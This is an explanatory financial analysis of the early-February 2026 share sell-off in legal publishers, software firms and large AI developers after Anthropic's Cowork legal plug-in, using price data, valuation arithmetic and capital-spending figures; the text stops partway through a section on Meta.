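# Why AI developers' shares fell alongside the firms threatened by Anthropic's legal tool in February 2026

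## The legal tool, the companies involved and what moves a share price

In early February 2026 investors sold shares in companies that provide legal databases, financial data or office software, some of whose work new artificial intelligence (AI) tools might take over. At nearly the same time, they sold shares in companies that build AI. The obvious trigger for the first fall was Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, releasing add-ons for its Claude Cowork product on Friday 30 January, including one for legal work. On Tuesday 3 February shares in legal publishers and software firms dropped sharply. The second fall is harder to explain. By mid-February shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent) had also fallen, although evidence that AI can do a lawyer's routine work looks, at first sight, like good news for companies that were spending hundreds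 of billions of dollars on AI.

### What Anthropic released

Claude Cowork is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. The user gives it access to a folder on a computer and a job to do, such as sorting files, drafting a report or filling in a spreadsheet. It runs on the same models as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but has a simpler interface. Cowork had already been out for more than two weeks by the end of January. As Goodman points out in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, its own release did not rattle the markets, but the plug-ins did.

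A plug-in is a bundle of files that adapts Cowork to one kind of job. Anthropic's launch post, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, lists four components: skills (written know-how for a type of task), connectors (links to other software), slash commands (short typed instructions that start a set procedure) and sub-agents (helpers that take on part of the work). Users can change a plug-in without writing code. Anthropic open-sourced eleven plug-ins that its own staff had built and used, and offered them to all paying customers as a research preview. One is for legal work, and the others cover productivity, company-wide search, sales, finance, data, marketing, customer support, product management, biology research and creating new plug-ins. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) quotes Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for enterprise, as saying that customers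 could now "delegate entire projects".

The legal plug-in is for in-house lawyers, who handle their own company's contracts. Most of its value depends on a text file that Anthropic calls the playbook, in which the legal team writes down what it will and will not accept. In the sample playbook in Anthropic's technical guide, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the standard position on liability is a mutual cap equal to twelve months of fees, anything from six to twenty-four months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap goes to a senior lawyer. The user uploads a contract and explains which side the company is on and when the deal has to close. Claude then compares the contract with the playbook clause by clause, marks each clause green, yellow or red, and proposes replacement wording for the yellow and red ones. A second command sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements into the same three colours.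 Green ones can go for signature, yellow ones have particular points for a lawyer to look at, and red ones need a full review. Other commands look up existing agreements with a supplier, prepare briefings and draft replies to common requests.

Anthropic says the plug-in "does not provide legal advice", and adds on its product page, *Legal*, that licensed attorneys should review all outputs. The sample playbook reflects American practice (Delaware, New York and California), so a legal team in London or Amsterdam has to rewrite it before relying on the results.

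People who work with such tools were not very impressed by the technology. Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the plug-in is "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any large language model. Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, said that anyone could already have built the same thing in Claude Code, but he was struck by how easily anyone could now use it. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, rated it below the products of Harvey and Legora, two legal AI start-ups.

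So the plug-in's quality can't explain much of what followed. Investors seem to have reacted to what it implied about Anthropic's plans. Until then Anthropic had mostly supplied models to software companies, which built products on them and sold those to lawyers. AJ Bell's *Why Anthropic's AI tool is sparking turmoil for data and software firms* described the supplier as having become a direct competitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) argued that legal software vendors selling little more than a wrapper around somebody else's model were in trouble, because their customers might save money by going straight to Anthropic or OpenAI. The same reasoning applied outside law. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that "tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance", and ten of the eleven plug-ins were already for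 something other than law.

Behan instead thought Anthropic released the tool to show what its model could do, so that other firms would build legal products on it. Anthropic later formed partnerships with several of the companies whose shares had fallen, which somewhat supports his view, but investors in the first week of February did not have that evidence.

### Four groups of companies

The companies in this story fall into four groups, and the labels below keep the same meaning throughout.

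| Group | What puts a company in it | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened firm | Investors thought AI tools might replace its products | Thomson Reuters, RELX, Wolters Kluwer, LegalZoom, Salesforce, Adobe |
| Listed developer | It builds its own AI models and has publicly traded shares | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta |
| Private lab | It builds AI models but had no publicly traded shares in February 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
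| Chip supplier | It sells the processors that AI data centres run on | Nvidia |

The threatened firms are in different businesses. Thomson Reuters owns the Westlaw legal database, RELX owns its rival LexisNexis, and Wolters Kluwer sells legal analytics. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) (the news agency is itself part of Thomson Reuters) also lists falls in the shares of financial data companies such as FactSet and Morningstar, the credit-data company Experian, the publisher Pearson and the advertising groups Omnicom and Publicis. These firms don't all face the same danger. Many software companies charge by the "seat", a fee for each person who uses the program, and lose income if Claude does the work or if the customer needs fewer staff. RELX also charges for access to case law that it owns, which a plug-in does not contain.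 But investors had changed their minds about all of these firms. Traders and analysts told Reuters that data and professional services companies had once looked like major beneficiaries of AI.

Money that Microsoft or Meta spends on processors is income for Nvidia, so news about spending can move the shares of listed developers and chip suppliers in opposite directions. The bank UBS applied this reasoning when it downgraded American technology shares in February. It expected growth in data-centre spending to slow, which it thought might please shareholders of the companies doing the spending and hurt some of their suppliers. On this view, it's a little odd that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta all fell by similar amounts on 3 February.

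Some companies belong in two groups. Microsoft, the important one, is a listed developer that also sells Word, PowerPoint and other office software by the seat. In an article about a new Claude model that Anthropic released that same week, Fortune (2026) named Microsoft alongside Salesforce and Workday among the vendors under threat. The new model came with an add-in that makes slide decks inside PowerPoint, competing directly with Microsoft's own AI assistant, Copilot. Oracle sells business software, and UBS also counted it among the five biggest spenders on data centres, so both worries apply to it even though it isn't known for AI models of its own.

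Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed on a stock exchange in February 2026, so stock market investors who thought the plug-in would benefit Anthropic could not buy its shares. Private investors could buy shares in negotiated funding rounds, and demand was strong. According to Goodman, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion on 12 February, during the sell-off, while OpenAI was reportedly arranging a round at $830 billion. But a funding round sets a price only once every few months, so neither company had a daily share price that could reflect good news. Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing this year, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026), and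 the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### What moves a share price

A share is a claim on a slice of the cash that a company will produce in future. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because the buyer has to wait for it and might never see it, so investors discount it. If they want a yearly return of *r*, and expect the company to produce cash per share of C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, the share is worth

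P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

This sum is the present value of the expected cash. If cash grows forever at a steady rate *g* that is smaller than *r*, the sum simplifies to P = C₁/(r − g).

Suppose investors expect $5 of cash per share next year, growing by 4 per cent a year for ever, and want a return of 9 per cent. The share is worth 5/(0.09 − 0.04), or $100. About $37 of that comes from the first ten years, and the other $63 comes from cash more than a decade away, which investors can only guess at. Now suppose that a new product leads investors to expect cash per share to stay flat after year ten. The price falls at once to about $71, even though no client has cancelled and the forecast for the next ten years is unchanged.

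Panic sometimes causes a share price to fall 29 per cent in a day, but the arithmetic shows that such a fall can happen without it, because most of a growing company's price depends on its expected growth. Kennedy had this in mind when he described the sell-off as "more a bet against future growth than against survival". He thought that Thomson Reuters' growth had become harder to believe in, not that the company would disappear.

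A share price can also fall when investors keep the same forecasts but become less sure of them. If that doubt leads investors in the example to want a return of 10 per cent instead of 9, the price drops to about $83. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders made a similar point to Reuters. He said software and data companies had enjoyed a premium because their future income was so easy to predict, and that fast progress in AI was eroding that premium.

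A share's price already reflects what investors expect, so good results raise it only if they are better than expected. Results that only match high expectations can lower it.

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. AJ Bell cites an estimate that the plug-ins wiped nearly $300 billion of market value from software, data and services companies. This means that the total value of their shares fell by that amount, not that anyone paid out the money. Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which for the listed developers mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. Free cash flow, the quantity used in the formula, is the cash that remains for shareholders after capital spending is subtracted from the cash from operations.

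Capital spending therefore reduces near-term cash in exchange for later cash that may not come. If the company in the example puts all of next year's $5 into a data centre, its free cash flow that year is zero and the share loses about $4.60 of value today. To make up for this, the data centre has to add 45 cents to free cash flow every year after that. Shareholders have reason to welcome the spending if they expect it to earn more than this, and to sell if they expect less.

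An AI bubble exists when the prices of AI-related shares are higher than future profits can justify. In terms of the formula, investors have assumed values of C that the companies will never deliver. A bubble is hard to identify at the time because nobody will know how much cash the companies produce until years later. A fall in prices doesn't prove there was a bubble, because prices can also fall when investors make a mistake.

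### The puzzle

*The first tech wobble of 2026 revives AI bubble fears* (2026), published by the London business paper City AM on 13 February, covered both groups of falls. It began with Anthropic's legal tool and the drop in shares of RELX, Pearson, Experian and Wolters Kluwer. It then reported that unease had broadened on Thursday 12 February, when Meta, Amazon, Apple and SoftBank, a Japanese investor with large AI holdings, also fell. Towards the end, a single sentence described AI as both "a source of competitive risk" and a cause of renewed fears of a bubble.

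Those two fears are hard to reconcile. AI is a competitive risk to Thomson Reuters only if the tools are good enough to win its customers, whereas people who call AI a bubble usually mean that it will earn much less than its backers hope. Olson mocked investors for switching from one belief to the other within a week. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* likewise pointed out that AI shares had already fallen sharply in 2026 before other shares crashed because AI might turn out to be useful.

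WBUR's *Tech stocks plunge as investors fret over AI spending and disruption* (2026), a radio item from 6 February, treated the week as two sell-offs with separate causes. On that account, the big technology companies fell because four of them had forecast capital spending of $650 billion for the year, while Anthropic's tools set off "a different kind of selloff" in software. If so, the two groups fell at the same time mostly by coincidence.

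City AM's examples give this some support, though the listed developers did not all move in the same direction. Microsoft reported revenue above forecasts, but its shares fell by almost 10 per cent, their worst day since March 2020. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, attributed the fall to growth in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, that was only close to expectations, and to an order backlog that depended too heavily on a few customers. Neither reason concerns contract review. Meta's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on strong advertising results, even though the company raised its planned capital spending to between $115 billion and $135 billion. City AM did not date either move, which matters because a plug-in released on 30 January cannot have caused an earlier fall.

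## The order and size of the falls, 28 January to 24 February

Both moves that City AM left undated happened on Thursday 29 January, the day before Anthropic released the legal plug-in. Microsoft's shares fell 10.0 per cent, from $481.63 at the previous day's close to $433.50, and Meta's rose 10.4 per cent, from $668.73 to $738.31, according to the market-data service Stock Alarm (2026). Both companies had reported their quarterly results after the market closed on 28 January.

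City AM's article combines share moves from at least three trading days. Microsoft and Meta moved on 29 January, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell on Tuesday 3 February, and Apple, Meta and Amazon fell on Thursday 12 February. StatMuse (2026) shows Apple dropping from $275.50 to $261.73 on the 12th, which matches the 5 per cent that City AM gives. The article places that Thursday "exactly one week after the fact", but it came nine days after the fall in legal publishers and almost two weeks after the release. Because the article mentions the legal tool well before Microsoft's worst day since 2020, readers could easily conclude that the tool caused Microsoft's fall.

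The table below lists the main days in order, with percentage changes from the previous day's close. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, represents the whole market.

| Date | Threatened firms | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Software fund falls for a third day | −10.0 | +0.7 | – | +10.4 | slight fall |
| 3 February | LegalZoom nearly −20, Thomson Reuters −16, RELX −14, Wolters Kluwer −13 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −2 | −2.1 | −0.8 |
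| 4 February | Software selling continues | +0.7 | −2.0 | −2 | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| 5 February | Thomson Reuters closes 24 per cent below its 28 January price | −5.0 | −0.5 | −5 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| 6 and 9 February together | – | +5.1 | −2.1 | −6 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 12 February | Logistics firms fall | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| 24 February | Software shares regain part of their losses | +1.2 | −0.2 | +2 | +0.3 | – |

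Dashes mark gaps in the data. Most of the Amazon figures come from Options Analysis Suite's *AMZN Options History* (2026), which records a price near the end of each day instead of the official close, so the table rounds them to whole numbers. The error is small. For 23 February, the recorded price is $204.84, while Marketlog's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN)* (2026) gives an official close of $205.27.

Comparing these four companies with the S&P 500 slightly understates how badly they did, because they are among the index's largest members and their own falls lowered it.

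### Late January

Microsoft's fall on 29 January had almost nothing to do with the wider market. The S&P 500 closed at a record 6,978.60 on 27 January, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 1/27/2026* (2026), and was within three points of that level on 2 February. Microsoft's shares fell 12 per cent over the same four sessions. Trading in them was about twice as heavy on 29 January as on 3 February, the day of the legal sell-off.

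The threatened firms' shares were already falling too, and the legal plug-in accelerated the decline. Easton, Ren and Reinicke report in Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that BlackRock's iShares fund of software shares dropped 15 per cent in January, its worst month since 2008. Anthropic released the plug-ins only on the last trading day of that month. Thomson Reuters shares closed at 158.91 Canadian dollars on 28 January, a few cents above their lowest price in a year and 47 per cent below their highest, according to Fund Library's *Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2026). Investors had been worrying about AI and legal publishing since the previous summer.

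Anthropic released the plug-in on a Friday. On Monday 2 February, the first full trading day after the release, the S&P 500 rose and Alphabet gained 1.7 per cent to reach $343.69, its highest close of the period in Stock Alarm's figures. Microsoft and Meta each fell by about 1.5 per cent. If investors saw the plug-in as bad news for companies that build AI, they did not act on it until Tuesday.

### 3 and 4 February

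The selling on Tuesday 3 February began in London before the American market opened, with RELX, Experian and the London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data. It then spread through most of the software industry. Goldman Sachs's basket of American software shares lost 6 per cent, its biggest one-day fall since the tariff scare of April 2025, and the iShares fund lost 4.6 per cent, its sixth daily fall in a row.

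Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal* gives the falls in the three big legal publishers as 16, 14 and 13 per cent. The companies' legal businesses alone do not easily explain these falls. Thomson Reuters earns 45 per cent of its operating profit from legal products, but RELX and Wolters Kluwer earn only 10 to 13 per cent of theirs. Even if investors had decided that RELX's legal business was worthless and valued its other profits as before, its shares should have fallen slightly less than they did. Investors must have marked down its other businesses as well, or sold without working out how much the legal business was worth. The size of the falls surprised Morningstar's analysts, who left their estimates of all three companies' value unchanged.

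Published figures for the same day often differ because some use closing prices and others use prices from partway through the session. City AM reported RELX down close to 11 per cent and Wolters Kluwer down almost 9, probably before the worst of the selling. Thomson Reuters closed 16 per cent lower, and reports of a fall of about 18 per cent seem to refer to its low during the day. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell as much as 2.4 per cent before closing 1.6 per cent lower. Microsoft's fall of 12.6 per cent on 29 January was also its low during the day, not its closing figure.

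All four listed developers fell by more than the S&P 500 on 3 February. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also fell by more than the Nasdaq 100, while Alphabet fell by less. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/3/2026* (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the shares that weighed most on the market, but reports that most companies in the S&P 500 rose. A general sell-off therefore doesn't explain the developers' falls, but those falls were modest. The largest, Microsoft's, was 2.9 per cent, less than a fifth of Thomson Reuters' fall.

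The pattern changed on Wednesday, when Microsoft, whose office software was among the products under threat, rose 0.7 per cent and Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, fell 3.3 per cent. Alphabet and Amazon each lost about 2 per cent. Choe and Lichtenberg (2026) report in *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days* that more than twice as many S&P 500 shares rose as fell, and that technology shares weighed most on the index. The chip supplier AMD dropped 17.3 per cent even though its profit and sales forecast both beat expectations. A contract-review tool seems unlikely to explain that fall. AMD's shares had doubled in a year, and the forecast may not have been good enough to support the higher price.

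### Alphabet's and Amazon's results

Alphabet reported after the close on 4 February and said that it would spend more on AI than investors had expected. Its shares opened more than 6 per cent lower the next morning and were down 8 per cent at one point, but they recovered almost completely by the close. *Stock Market Today, Feb. 5* (2026) reports that they closed 0.54 per cent lower on more than twice their usual trading volume, a smaller fall than the S&P 500's 1.2 per cent.

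The large falls on 5 February were in Microsoft, which lost 5.0 per cent, and Amazon, which lost about the same. Neither had published new results at the time. Microsoft did considerably worse that day than on 3 February.

Amazon reported its results that evening and announced capital spending of $200 billion for the year, about $50 billion more than analysts had forecast. On Friday 6 February its shares fell roughly another 6 per cent, the most in six months, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Alphabet lost 2.5 per cent and Meta 1.3 per cent, while Microsoft gained 1.9 per cent.

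The rest of the market was recovering by then. Over Friday and the following Monday the S&P 500 gained 2.4 per cent and Microsoft 5.1 per cent, while Amazon lost about 6 per cent and Alphabet 2.1 per cent. This was the month's clearest split between the listed developers and the market, and it came just after Amazon and Alphabet had published their spending plans.

Thomson Reuters also published results that week. On 5 February it reported a 5 per cent rise in quarterly profit and kept its financial targets for 2026. Its shares nevertheless closed that day at 120.95 Canadian dollars, as Stockwatch's *Globe says Thomson Reuters's Hasker remains bullish* (2026) records. That was 24 per cent below their price on 28 January, and more than half of the loss came on 3 February. The company's chief executive, Steve Hasker, told the Globe and Mail that the plunge in software and data companies "represents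 anxiety and not fundamentals".

### From the near-record of 10 February to the rebound

On 10 February the S&P 500 briefly rose above its all-time high, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/10/2026* (2026). Microsoft closed that day 14 per cent below its price of 28 January, and Amazon was about 15 per cent below its price of 2 February. A general loss of confidence in American companies therefore doesn't explain these falls.

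On 12 February, by contrast, most of the market fell. The S&P 500 lost 1.57 per cent and the Nasdaq composite, which covers all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 2.04 per cent. City AM cites Apple, Meta and Amazon as examples of the unease, but does not mention that Microsoft and Alphabet fell by 0.6 per cent each, much less than the market. Apple, which fell the most of the big technology companies named, is not on UBS's list of the five companies likely to spend the most on data centres.

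On 12 February, shares in the network-equipment maker Cisco fell 12.3 per cent after it warned that expensive memory chips would reduce its profits, and logistics companies' shares fell on fears that AI might take over matching freight with lorries. Jason Borbora-Sheen, a portfolio manager at Ninety One, told City AM that some investors could also have been cutting their risks ahead of inflation figures. With several possible influences, the day is poor evidence for any single explanation of why the developers' shares fell, although City AM's account of spreading unease rests mainly on it.

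Reuters (2026) reported on 12 February that Microsoft's shares were down 16 per cent since the start of the year and Amazon's more than 11 per cent, while the S&P 500 was still up by over 1 per cent. Amazon went on to have its longest run of daily losses in about twenty years.

Software companies got no relief until 24 February, when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit, Docusign, FactSet and others, so that Claude would use their programs rather than bypass them. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares jumped but did not make up their earlier losses. An index of American software and services companies had fallen 25 per cent between 12 January, when Anthropic introduced Cowork, and 23 February.

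The listed developers gained much less from the announcement. Microsoft rose 1.2 per cent, recovering about a third of the previous day's loss, and Meta barely moved. Alphabet slipped 0.2 per cent even though its email service, Gmail, was among the products that Cowork would connect to. If fear of Anthropic's tools had been the main reason these shares were down, good news about the tools should probably have lifted them more. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and Amazon rose nearly 2 per cent.

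### What the headline totals measure

Three large sums recur in accounts of these weeks. They cover different companies and dates, and all three include Microsoft, so they are not successive stages of one loss.

| Headline total | Companies covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than $285 billion | American software and services companies in an S&P index | 3 February only |
| Almost $1 trillion | Software companies in the iShares fund | Seven days to 4 February |
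| More than $1 trillion | The technology companies spending most on AI | About two weeks to 13 February |

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* ties the $285 billion to a 4 per cent fall in the S&P Software & Services Index. AJ Bell cited nearly $300 billion for "software, data and services companies", which is probably the same estimate described more loosely. If the total covers the index, it excludes RELX and Wolters Kluwer, the European publishers at the centre of the story, but includes Microsoft, a listed AI developer. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so its fall of $12.16 a share that day took some $90 billion off its market value. Microsoft would then account for nearly a third of the best-known measure of software's losses.

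The next total has the same problem on a larger scale. On the morning of 5 February, Ford and Reinicke (2026) wrote in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* that the companies in the iShares fund had lost almost $1 trillion in seven days, and attributed the loss to fear that AI would replace them. But the fund holds Microsoft, which lost more than $350 billion of market value on 29 January, one of those seven days. So over a third of the loss came before the legal plug-in was available, after Microsoft reported results that investors disliked for other reasons.

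*A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) gives the figure for the big spenders and also a larger one, nearly $1.5 trillion. The difference seems to come mostly from the starting date. The smaller sum covers roughly the two weeks before the article, while the larger one appears to go back to 28 January and so to include Microsoft's worst day. Adding either sum to the trillion dollars lost by software companies would count Microsoft twice.

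The size of each company's fall also depends on the starting date. From the close on 28 January to 13 February, Microsoft lost 17 per cent and Alphabet 9 per cent, but Meta lost only 4 per cent, because most of its decline reversed its gain of 29 January. Wittenstein and Vlastelica use different starting points, which makes the falls look more alike. They write that Microsoft and Amazon had each lost more than 16 per cent since 28 January, that Alphabet was 11 per cent below a recent peak, and that Meta had fallen 13 per cent since the rally that followed its results.

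### What the order rules out

The largest single fall covered here came before the plug-in, so the plug-in cannot have caused it. Microsoft's shares fell by about $80 between 28 January and 13 February, and $48 of that, or 60 per cent, came on 29 January.

The legal tool also can't have caused much of the rest through an immediate reaction on 3 February. That day accounts for about 15 per cent of Microsoft's loss up to 13 February, about the same proportion of Meta's fall from its 29 January peak, and 10 or 11 per cent of Alphabet's and Amazon's declines from their 2 February prices. By contrast, more than half of Thomson Reuters' 24 per cent loss came in one session, as would be expected from a direct reaction.

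The listed developers' shares did not all move together either. On 29 January one rose by a tenth while another fell by a tenth, and on 5 February Meta rose slightly while Microsoft and Amazon fell by about 5 per cent. If investors had decided that AI companies in general were overpriced, these shares should have fallen more evenly, unless investors thought some were much more overpriced than others.

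Alphabet and Amazon would have announced their spending plans that week even if Anthropic had released nothing, but the software sell-off may have affected how investors received them. The dates alone don't show whether investors would have reacted as badly to $200 billion of spending without the two days of alarm.

Microsoft's 5 per cent fall on 5 February is the hardest to explain. It came less than a day after Alphabet announced its spending plans, which suggests that investors were worried about the cost of AI. But Alphabet's own shares ended the day almost where they had started, and shares in software companies, Microsoft's industry, had fallen sharply two days earlier.

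## How spending plans lowered developers' share prices

The listed developers Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all reported results between 28 January and 5 February, around the time of Anthropic's news, and all four were spending more on AI than investors had expected. Investors who doubted that the companies would recover the money had reason to sell their shares.

Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) included their spending plans for the year in their results announcements. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave its plan on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Microsoft gave no figure for calendar 2026 and reported only the $37.5 billion it had spent in the last three months of 2025.

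| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | What analysts had expected | Shares on the next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | Less than the plan | +10.4 per cent |
| Microsoft | – | No total given | Slower growth in spending | −10.0 per cent |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–120 billion | −0.5 per cent |
| Amazon | $131.8 billion | About $200 billion | About $150 billion | About −6 per cent |

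Alphabet's plan was the biggest surprise. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). The average forecast in a separate survey by the data company LSEG, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026), was $115.3 billion. Alphabet had spent $52.5 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2026), so it was planning to more than triple its spending in two years.

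The size of the surprise doesn't predict how the shares moved, though. Alphabet's planned spending exceeded forecasts by more than Amazon's did, in both dollars and percentage terms, but Alphabet's shares barely fell.

### Why the published totals differ

Totals for the whole group range from $600 billion to $700 billion, mostly because journalists and analysts had to guess Microsoft's spending and did not all count the same companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend a total of between $490 billion and $520 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of these companies' spending, uses an estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Multiplying Microsoft's spending in its latest quarter by four gives $150 billion. The total for the four companies is therefore between $630 billion and $670 billion.

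WBUR's $650 billion and the Financial Times' $660 billion both fall in that range. *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety* (Oninvest, 2026) compares the $660 billion with $410 billion in 2025 and $245 billion in 2024. Wittenstein and Vlastelica give a less precise figure, "more than $600 billion", for the same four companies. City AM quotes UBS's figure of $700 billion, which also includes Oracle.

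Spending figures also depend on accounting choices. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data company FactSet of nearly $800 billion, including customers' prepayments and finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). That month Microsoft raised the working life it assumes for its data centres from 15 years to 25. As a result, some of its future leases would no longer count as capital spending, and it adjusted its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion. Its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

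### From spending to a lower share price

Higher spending reduces free cash flow first, most clearly at Amazon. In 2025 its operations brought in $139.5 billion in cash, and it spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment. After income from equipment sales and incentives, its free cash flow was $11.2 billion, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. If its operating cash grew by 20 per cent again in 2026, to $167 billion, Amazon would have about $17 billion left after the $150 billion of spending that analysts had expected, but would be $33 billion short if it spent $200 billion.

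Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS's wealth management arm made a similar calculation for the whole group. On 10 February, when the bank cut its recommendation on American technology shares from "attractive" to "neutral", she estimated that capital spending would take up almost 100 per cent of the big spenders' operating cash flow, against a ten-year average of 40 per cent. Out of every $100 their operations brought in, these companies used to have about $60 left for dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions or savings, and would now have almost nothing. Most of the fall in Microsoft's and Amazon's shares came before the downgrade, so UBS didn't cause it, but the note gives a good idea of what worried investors.

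A company that spends all its operating cash has to use its savings, pay less to shareholders, issue new shares or borrow. Hoffmann-Burchardi thought outside money was funding a growing share of the spending. Meta's accounts show that this change had begun by the last quarter of 2025, when the company borrowed $29.9 billion, doubling its long-term debt to $58.7 billion. It bought back no shares that quarter, after buying back $26.2 billion earlier in the year. Amazon raised $14.9 billion of long-term debt in the same quarter.

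Neither company was close to financial trouble, and Meta alone held $81.6 billion in cash and securities. A company that borrows receives cash in exchange for its promise to repay, so borrowing does not by itself destroy value. But the company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders, so shareholders carry more of the risk if the data centres earn less than expected. They may then want a higher return, which lowers the share price.

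The effect on reported profit comes later, because accountants spread the price of a server over the years in which the company expects to use it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose 38 per cent in 2025, to $21.1 billion, and Ashkenazi told analysts to expect faster growth in 2026. Investors who judge a share by the company's profits could therefore foresee several years of rising costs from equipment that Alphabet had already bought or promised to buy.

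An investor who subtracts both the purchase of equipment and its depreciation counts the same cost twice, because depreciation isn't an extra outflow of cash. Depreciation does show how soon a company expects to replace the equipment. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, so it has much less time to earn the money back than the owner of a railway or a power station.

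All of this lowers the value of the shares only if too little revenue follows, and analysts asked Microsoft about that on 28 January. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley noted that the shares were falling even though earnings had grown 24 per cent. He put this down to spending growing faster than expected and the Azure cloud business growing perhaps a little slower. Amy Hood, the finance chief, replied that Azure's growth didn't include the whole return, because Microsoft was keeping many of its new processors for its own products and research. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40 per cent instead of 39 if it had received all the processors that arrived in the previous six months.

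Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft could count on six years of revenue from its servers when its contracts had an average of two and a half years left. Hood answered that customers had already contracted for most of the new AI processors for most of their useful life. That answer is reassuring as long as the customers can pay, and OpenAI alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the order backlog.

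### A payback calculation

How much revenue would be enough? Suppose a company spends an extra $70 billion, roughly the gap between the top of Alphabet's range and the LSEG forecast. The equipment lasts six years and shareholders want a return of 10 per cent. The yearly cash *A* that exactly repays an investment *I* over *n* years at a required return *r* is

A = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With these numbers, *A* is about $16.1 billion. This is the cash left after electricity, staff, tax and other running costs, so the extra revenue has to be larger.

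If the equipment brings in only $10 billion a year, six years of that income are worth about $44 billion today, so shareholders lose about $26 billion on the $70 billion purchase. Even at $12 billion a year, which adds up to slightly more than the purchase price, they would lose almost $18 billion because the money arrives over six years.

The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. If newer chips make it obsolete after four years, it has to bring in about $22 billion a year. But part of the money buys buildings, which last much longer. Alphabet put about 60 per cent of its technical spending at the end of 2025 into servers, and the rest into data centres and networking equipment. If the other 40 per cent lasted 20 years, the required cash would drop to about $13 billion a year.

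Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion when it announced its plan, so its 0.5 per cent fall the next day took a little over $20 billion off its value. This is probably close to the $26 billion in the example only by coincidence. The S&P 500 fell by more that day, and at Alphabet's lowest point the loss was over $300 billion, more than four times the extra spending itself.

The other losses are also too large for the calculation to explain. Amazon has about 10.8 billion shares, so the fall in its share price on 6 February removed roughly $130 billion of market value. Its spending plan exceeded forecasts by $50 billion, which is the most it could lose on the extra equipment. By mid-February the four companies had lost nearly $1.5 trillion of market value, by the widest count. Wasting the entire $660 billion would explain less than half of that loss.

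Investors must therefore have changed their minds about more than one year's budget. They may have expected the overspending to continue. If the company in the example makes the same bad investment every year for ever, losing $26 billion of value each time, the losses have a combined present value of about $290 billion. Alphabet's shares lost 9 per cent between 28 January and 13 February, or roughly $360 billion, so an expectation of continued overspending could explain a fall of about this size.

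Investors who doubted the new data centres might also have begun to doubt the $655 billion that the four companies spent in 2024 and 2025. Or they may have wanted a higher return for the added risk. In the example near the start of this account, raising the required return from 9 to 10 per cent cut the share price by 17 per cent. Microsoft's shares happened to fall by the same percentage over those two weeks. Share prices alone can't show which of these changes mattered most. Microsoft's shareholders also had to consider whether its existing software profits were safe, which is a separate matter from the cost of data centres.

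### Meta's rise on higher spending

Meta is a counterexample. It announced plans to raise its capital spending by 59 to 87 per cent, and its shares rose 10.4 per cent the next day. With about 2.5 billion shares, that rise added about $175 billion to its market value, more than the most it planned to spend that year.

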